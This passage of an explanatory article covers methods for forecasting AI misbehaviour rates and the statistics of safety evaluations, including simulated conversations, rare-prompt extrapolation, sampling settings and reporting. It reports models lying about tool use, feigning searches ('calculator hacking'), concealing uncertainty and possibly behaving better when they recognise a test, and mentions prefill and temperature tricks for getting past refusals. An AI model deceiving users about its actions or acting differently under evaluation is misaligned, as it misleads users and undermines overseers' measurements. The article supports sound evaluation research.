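The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the simulation predicted nearly all of the rise. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall, but it rose, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

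Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so even a forecast of no change from the previous model should correlate well. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that simpler forecast on GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, so the results did not support their main hypothesis that it would be more accurate ($p = 0.66$). The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

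The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blinded, while those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, shortly before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new simulation was more accurate than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in 8 of 9 categories. They later corrected a mistake in their calculation of those rates, which reduced the count to 6 of 9 ($p = 0.047$). Because they had seen the outcomes by then, they say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

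### Where the errors came from

To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. These conversations were on-policy, so any gap between the simulated and real rates comes from the testing environment. Comparing these results with GPT-5.4's answers to the GPT-5.2 conversations isolates the effect of using the older conversations.

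The environment caused most of the large errors. They estimate that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different sampling software from the live product's. They have since fixed this, but they don't specify how the two differed. This matters for any evaluation that claims to copy production, because the same model misbehaved at a very different rate on the same conversations.

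The figure of 2.5 may make the older conversations look slightly better than they are. If the environment suppressed calculator hacking almost completely, the rate would be near zero with either set of conversations, and the comparison couldn't show how much the choice of conversations matters for that behaviour. Successive GPT-5 models are also fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well for a model with markedly new abilities.

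For the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones would have been better.

### New misbehaviour and recognisable tests

The audit in step 3 has had one real success, which was detecting calculator hacking from simulated answers alone in a retrospective run. That behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the audit would catch rarer new behaviours. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers, assuming their audit never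 misses a kind that appears at least ten times.

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like a test. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would with users, so the measured rate could be lower than the rate in deployment. When asked to distinguish evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the material from six groups of conventional tests.

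But the comparison covers only simulated conversations in which GPT-5.2 followed its own earlier answers. In a real forecast, another model wrote all the previous replies, and the change of style might reveal to the candidate model that it is being tested.

### Agents with simulated tools

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, and the files and websites they access may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools.

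The researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. If the new agent repeated a command from the original session, it could receive the original result.

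In a realism test, GPT-5.4 was given one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It was wrong 11.6% of the time with a bare simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four aids, about the rate expected from guessing. The second result shows only that this particular judge couldn't tell the difference. A forecast also requires evidence that the agent misbehaves as often in simulated continuations as in real ones, which this test doesn't provide.

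When GPT-5.4 continued its own past sessions with simulated tools, its misalignment rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. The paper gives no real rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with that prediction, so the agent version of the method has not been checked after release, as the chat version was.

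### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's logs, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, instead. Its creators gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. As starting points for a GPT-5 model, these conversations are about as off-policy as ordinary chat can be, because the requests are older and the answers come from much older models.

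Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in 100,000 public WildChat conversations. Forecasts of deployment misbehaviour rates based on these answers were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but a buyer using the forecasts to choose between two models would still often pick the wrong one.

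*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Old conversations can also bring out a fault that only the new model has. WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was known for it.

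Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks were about 37 times those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. It is still plausible that tool-related forecasts are worse, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

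An outside evaluator also can't read the model's private reasoning, which the judge used to spot some kinds of deception. Withholding it raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes test scenarios, and the two methods ranked these models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that extends to serious situations, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults such as made-up facts. They don't know which explanation is right, and the rankings aren't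 enough to tell. They also didn't have real misbehaviour rates for the other companies' models.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A simulation can only find failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. A service with a billion conversations would produce about a hundred such failures.

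Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests by estimating how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than they tested. Their "elicitation probability" generalises a prompt's harm probability to any behaviour an evaluator wants to count. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The worst of 100,000 user prompts should have an elicitation probability somewhere near $Q(100{,}000)$.

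The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which increases with $p$. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score is close to a straight line at the top end. They fit the line

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

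to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts. In terms of $Q$, every tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same constant.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The value of $-\log Q$ (natural logarithm) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor repeatedly gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

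| Prompts, $n$ | $-\log Q(n)$ | Harm probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A developer who saw no misbehaviour rate above 0.1% in the test would learn to expect a prompt with a rate of about 2% among the first 100,000. By contrast, Angell and colleagues' forecast for unseen prompts can't exceed the highest rate already measured.

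### What stands in for the harm probability

Measuring a harm probability of 0.01% by sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid sampling by using probabilities that the model computes in a single pass. For a request about a dangerous substance, one proxy for the risk is the probability that the model answers with a particular sentence containing the instructions. This is easy to compute, but it understates the risk, perhaps by a lot, because it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

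Another proxy is the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given that the model has already written the words before it. Because this skips the point where the model would normally refuse, it applies to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer and overestimates the risk from everyone else. A smaller set of experiments counted how many sampled full answers contained that word. This is closest to the real probability of harm, but it can count a refusal that happens to mention the word.

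Probabilities taken directly from the model describe sampling at $T=1$ without truncation, so the forecast may be too high for a product that uses top-p.

### How well the extrapolation worked

The main experiment covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 requests about each substance. Jones and colleagues measured the proxies on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

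The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, the share was 86%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts are therefore roughly right, but some are too far off to be useful, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones.

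The forecasts tended to err on the safer side. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's average error was also larger, at 2.4 orders of magnitude. This makes sense, since a bell curve is shaped mostly by the many ordinary prompts, while the risk being forecast depends on the worst ones.

Ten points are not many for fitting a line that must extend a hundred times further than the data, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result can depend on which prompts happened to be in the test. They also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption fails if attackers learn from each refusal or if new kinds of jailbreak become popular.

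### Which settings users can still choose

These forecasts describe a product only if the evaluator uses the product's sampling settings. Outsiders can no longer change these settings for some leading hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5 returns an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic applies the same rule to Claude Sonnet 5 and advises developers to guide the model through the prompt instead. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also lists sampling parameters among the settings that cause an error, and Anthropic tells developers to remove all three parameters for Claude Haiku 5.5.

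Anthropic removed these controls gradually. Its *Release Notes* for 2025 show that developers could set top-p only between 0.95 and 1 when a model used extended thinking, a mode for reasoning at length. From Claude Opus 4.1 on, they could set temperature or top-p but not both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still has this limit. OpenAI had earlier fixed the temperature of its first reasoning models at 1.

Therefore, nobody outside Anthropic can run a greedy test on these newer Claude models. A test at the default settings uses the same sampling settings as anyone who uses the model through the same interface, so the mismatch between greedy tests and sampled products disappears. Users also can't raise the temperature to get past a refusal. But outsiders can't measure how the risk depends on temperature, or reproduce a greedy result that a developer has published.

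Default sampling settings can also change. The *Release Notes* give a default temperature of 1 and record that in May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve the quality of answers. If a model refuses a prompt with a first-token probability of 0.995 and otherwise answers harmfully, the probability of a harmful answer at the default settings would have fallen from 0.5% to zero, with no change to the model.

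Some test software may hide the restriction. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter will get ordinary sampled answers and may report them as greedy.

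The remaining setting is effort, which controls how long the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering and its default effort is medium, whereas the default for Claude Opus 5 was high. Effort is part of the policy because it changes which answers are likely. Tests that run these two models at "default settings" therefore differ in effort as well as in model.

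Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejects requests that supply the start of its answer. This blocks the attack that the key-word proxy of Jones and colleagues describes, and prevents outsiders from using the Markov chain method of Dorman and colleagues, which needs the model to continue a partly written text.

None of these limits apply to a model whose weights are public. Whoever runs it can choose any temperature, remove top-p, and replace or omit the system prompt. Each operator can therefore deploy a different policy, and the developer's recommended settings describe only the deployments that use them.

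## Choosing settings, sample sizes and reported figures

An evaluator who controls the sampling settings must choose which ones to test, how many prompts to use and how many answers to sample per prompt. The right choices depend on the decision the test is meant to inform. In the table, $\bar h$ is the mean harm probability over the relevant prompts.

| Decision | Figure to report | Settings | Prompts and answers |
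|---|---|---|---|
| Is the product safe enough for ordinary users? | $\bar h$ | Deployed policy | Many prompts from real use, one or a few answers each |
| How many incidents should the company prepare for? | $M\bar h$ for $M$ answers | Deployed policy | The same, plus a forecast of traffic |
| What can a persistent attacker obtain? | ASR@N, with N set by the attempts a service allows | Deployed policy, plus any setting users can change | Hundreds or thousands of answers to each severe request |
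| Should a developer publish the weights? | $\bar h$ and ASR@N under the worst plausible setting | Several temperatures and truncation rules, without system prompt or filters | One set of prompts to find the worst setting, another to measure it |
| Is a new version safer than the old one? | Mean difference on the same prompts | Identical for both; greedy decoding as a quick check | Many prompts, several answers each |

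The first two rows need the same measurement, but forecasting incidents also multiplies its error. Suppose a judge flags 4 of 200,000 answers, each to a different randomly chosen request, and the product will give 2 million answers a week. The expected number of incidents is 40 a week. Because 4 is a small count, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the forecast ranges from about 11 to 102 incidents a week. The requests also have to come from real traffic, as they did in OpenAI's simulation. A 2% harm rate on requests written to be dangerous can't be converted into a number of incidents without an estimate of how often users send such requests.

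Searching for the worst setting and reporting its estimated harm rate tends to overstate that rate. If twelve settings all have a true harm rate of 5%, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1 percentage point, the highest of the twelve estimates will average 6.6%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on some prompts and measuring its harm rate on others. A developer who is deciding whether to publish weights and varies only the temperature is testing against a weak attacker, because anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model or remove its refusal direction.

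### What greedy decoding is good for

Greedy tests are popular for decent reasons. On one machine with fixed software, a second run gives the same text, so if the score changes after someone edits the test code, the edit caused the change. A greedy test also needs only one answer per prompt, while a team that checks dozens of training checkpoints can't sample a thousand answers per prompt from each. And the team can compare two checkpoints on the same prompts without having to average over random draws.

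Greedy decoding has less of an advantage over sampling than it appears to. On a machine the evaluator controls, a fixed random seed makes sampled answers repeatable too, and on a shared service even greedy answers can vary. One sampled answer takes about as much compute as one greedy answer. Greedy decoding removes the variation between runs on the same prompts, but it gives no better precision if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond those prompts. With one yes-or-no label per prompt and an expected harm rate of $m$, the variance of a label across randomly chosen prompts is $m(1-m)$ under either method. For example, a 2% harm rate on 300 prompts has a standard error of 0.81 percentage points with both.

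*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Its example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer at $T=1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, with a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4. Averaging enough sampled answers per question brings the variance of the question scores close to 1/12, but repeating greedy runs leaves it at 1/4. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, greedy decoding also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

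The main drawback of a greedy test is that it biases the measured risk in an unknown direction, which also affects comparisons between model versions. A new greedy failure is worth investigating. But an unchanged greedy score is poor evidence that two versions are equally safe, because a refusal can become much less likely and still be the greedy answer.

### Greedy and sampled scores on ordinary benchmarks

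On tests of ability, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared one greedy score with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at $T=1$ and top-p 1. Each cell below gives the greedy score first and the sampled average second.

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
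| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| AlpacaEval (easier user requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |

Greedy decoding usually scored higher than sampling, by a wide margin in programming, where one unlikely token can break a program. On AlpacaEval, sampling did better for all three of these models. The choice of decoding method can also change a ranking. On Arena-Hard, Qwen led Llama by 0.2 points under greedy decoding and trailed it by 2.3 under sampling. Single sampled runs were also unreliable, since GPT-4-Turbo's best and worst HumanEval runs were 11 points apart.

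These models are old, and sampling without truncation is harsher than many products' default settings, so the gaps may well be smaller today. In Grover's later arithmetic tests, two instruction-trained models scored almost the same with greedy decoding as with sampling. Still, the programming results may also apply to harms that require skill. If a user wants working malicious code, a greedy test could overstate how much help one sampled answer provides and understate how much a hundred provide.

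Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how temperature affects measured risk. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024) found that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on how well nine models solved multiple-choice problems. But a model that has to end with one of a few letters has fewer ways to go wrong than one that writes a page of instructions.

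Variation between runs matters more when models have similar scores. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics, a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### More prompts or more answers

Suppose an evaluator draws $K$ prompts at random and samples $n$ answers to each. If $p$ is the harm probability of a prompt, the variance of the estimated mean is

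$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{K} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{Kn}$$

Miller derives the same split for test scores in general. The first term reflects which prompts happened to be in the test, and the second reflects which answers the model happened to give. Only the second term shrinks when $n$ grows.

Take 300 prompts with a mean harm probability of 2% and a $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ of 0.01. This is roughly what happens if the model answers about twelve of the prompts harmfully half the time and the others almost never. Then $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is $0.02 - 0.0104 = 0.0096$, and the standard errors, in percentage points, are:

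| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Generalising to new prompts | For these 300 prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

Going from 10 to 100 answers per prompt requires 27,000 more answers and hardly improves the general estimate. Collecting one answer to each of 3,000 different prompts would give a standard error of 0.26 points, less than half that of ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The last column applies when the prompts are a complete list and nobody needs to generalise beyond them. In that case, the extra answers do make the estimate more precise.

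Extra answers are also needed to find rare failures. If the probability of a harmful answer is 0.5%, a sample of ten answers will usually contain no harmful ones. A test designed to estimate the mean can therefore be nearly useless for estimating ASR@1000.

Miller warns against treating all the answers as independent. In the example with 100 answers per prompt, an evaluator who did so would report a standard error of 0.08 points instead of 0.58. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging the labels for each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the 300 averages. In its publication AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a more elaborate method, fitting a statistical model to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. This method also estimates how difficult each question is and where the variance comes from.

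### When no answer is harmful

If all $n$ answers to a prompt are harmless, the observed harm rate is zero and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a usable upper bound. It finds the harm probability at which a result as low as the observed one would have only a 5% chance. For zero harmful answers that is

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

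If no sampled answer is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3% after 100 answers, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. One harmful answer in 1,000 raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%. A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is higher, at 0.37% after 1,000 harmless answers. A report should therefore state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

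A 95% bound can fail one time in twenty, so if an evaluator calculates one for each of 300 prompts, several could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 300 bounds hold at once, the evaluator can divide the 5% chance of failure by 300. If 1,000 sampled answers to each prompt are all harmless, this raises each prompt's bound from 0.3% to 0.87%.

If an evaluator samples ten answers to each of 100 prompts and none are harmful, the upper bound on the product's mean harm probability is 3%. This bound is based on the number of prompts and is valid for any distribution of harm. Pooling the 1,000 answers would give a bound of 0.3%, which can be too low. For example, if a model always answers 1% of requests harmfully and always answers the rest harmlessly, a random selection of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing all the requests that lead to harm, however many answers the evaluator samples.

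All these bounds apply to harm as the judge labels it, so the bound on actual harm is higher if the judge misses harmful answers.

### Related prompts and paired comparisons

Prompts can also resemble one another, as when an evaluator writes ten rewordings of each request. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests with related questions. Write $s_i$ for the harmful share of the answers to prompt $i$, $\bar s$ for the average of these shares and $c$ for a group of related prompts. Then

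$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Adding up each group before squaring makes the standard error larger when a group's prompts tend to fail together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats mathematics questions in different languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. The threefold difference on DROP comes from questions that share a passage, although *evalci* attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item.

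The same problem could easily affect a safety test. If the 300 prompts in the example were ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and the shares of harmful answers for two rewordings of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with ten answers per prompt would be 1.4 points instead of 0.60.

When comparing two versions of a model, an evaluator can use the similarity between them to improve precision. Miller recommends running both on the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt. A prompt that is risky for one version is usually risky for the other, so much of the variation between prompts cancels. The smallest true difference that the test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

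$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/n + \sigma_B^2/n}{K}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference in harm probability across prompts, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the values of $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ for the two versions.

Suppose both versions resemble the earlier example and their harm probabilities have a correlation of 0.8, so $\omega^2$ is 0.004. With 300 prompts, the detectable difference $\delta$ is 2.5 percentage points with one answer per prompt, 1.2 with ten and 1.0 with a hundred. Repeated answers help more in a comparison than in measuring a single model, because going from one answer to ten halves $\delta$ but cuts the standard error of a single model's mean by only a quarter. Even with a hundred answers per prompt, the test would probably miss a rise from 2% to 2.5%, which is a quarter more harm.

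### What official guidance asks for

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most specific official advice on sampling settings. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It asks evaluators to document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k they use, and notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero. It also recommends running several trials per item and choosing statistics that fit the purpose, such as the mean for typical performance or worst-case figures for risk assessment.

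However, the document mainly covers capability tests. The Network leaves out refusal tests, red-teaming and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, where sampling settings matter most for harm. Its advice on settings doesn't depend on the subject of the test, so safety evaluators can still follow it.

As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and the rest for the final result. For a harm estimate, it is often better to reverse the split and keep most items for the final result. A mistaken choice between two nearly equal temperatures matters little, whereas a small final set makes the reported rate imprecise.

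The Network builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for more detail on settings. NIST announced the draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. In the announcement, NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

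In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, developers who sign must ensure that their evaluations are valid inside and outside the test environment and that others can reproduce them. The chapter's examples of good evidence include large enough samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions. Its requirements for model evaluations do not mention temperature or top-p.

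Two of the code's requirements nevertheless bear on sampling. Developers must match both the ability of relevant misusers to draw out dangerous behaviour and the model's expected context of use. A reasonable reading is that the first requires repeated attempts and the second requires the sampling settings used in deployment. A developer who reported one greedy answer per prompt would have trouble showing that it had met either requirement.

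The UK's AI Security Institute likewise holds, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. For a capability that needs only one success, the average over many attempts understates that limit.

Some developers already report results from repeated attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies, records pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 is the counterpart of ASR@5 for tests of ability, and counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Readers can't calculate the single-attempt success rate from pass@5 alone. A pass@5 of 50% could mean that the model has a 13% chance of solving each task on any given attempt, or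 that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

### A worked plan

Suppose a company wants to replace the model in its chat assistant. The product samples at $T=1$ with top-p 0.95, users can't change either setting, and the company closes an account after 20 clearly dangerous requests. The evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. Before running anything, write down the settings, the judge's threshold for harm and the results that would delay the release.
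2. Run the new model once with greedy decoding on 1,000 risky requests taken from real traffic. This is a cheap way to catch a broken prompt template or a model that has stopped refusing.
3. Sample ten answers to each of the 1,000 requests from the new model and ten from the old one, both with the product's system prompt, filters and settings.
4. Choose the 100 requests that would do the most damage if answered, without looking at the results so far, and sample 1,000 answers to each from the new model.
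5. Have people read flagged answers from every request that produced any, along with a random selection of unflagged ones.

If the requests are unrelated and the harm probabilities resemble those in the earlier example, step 3 gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. An estimated harm rate of 2% would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The comparison with the old model would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points.

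Step 4 deals with the persistent attacker. If none of the 100,000 answers is harmful, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the harm probability is below 0.76% for every one of the 100 requests. An attacker who makes 20 attempts at one request would then have at most a 14% chance of success. The company may find that too high for its most dangerous topics. To lower the 14% limit to 1.5%, the evaluators would need either about 10,000 answers per request or importance sampling, which the company can use because it has the model's weights.

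The whole plan takes 121,000 answers, including 100,000 for the 100 severe requests. A company with a smaller budget should cut the number of severe requests before it cuts the 1,000 requests in step 3, because using fewer requests in step 3 makes the estimate of ordinary risk less precise. A company that plans to publish the weights also needs a separate test without the system prompt and filters. That test needs to cover several temperatures with top-p switched off, and include fine-tuned copies of the model.

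### What to disclose

A reader can interpret a harm rate only with enough information to identify the policy and recalculate the uncertainty. A report should therefore include:

- the model version, the provider and the numerical precision of the weights;
- temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort and the limit on answer length, with confirmation that the service applied these settings and didn't ignore them;
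- the system prompt and filters, or a statement that the evaluators removed them;
- where the prompts came from, how many there were and which ones were related;
- the number of answers per prompt, and whether each attempt started a new conversation;
- the judge, its own sampling settings, its threshold for harm and how often people agreed with it;
- the exact statistic, including N for any ASR@N, with an interval calculated over prompts or groups of prompts;
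- any other settings the evaluators tried, and how they chose the one they report;
- the number of harmful answers to each prompt.

The counts in the last item take up one column in a data file and reveal nothing dangerous if the evaluators withhold the prompts. Other researchers can use the counts to calculate the mean, the flip rate and ASR@N for any N up to the number of answers sampled per prompt, even if the evaluators reported only one of these figures.
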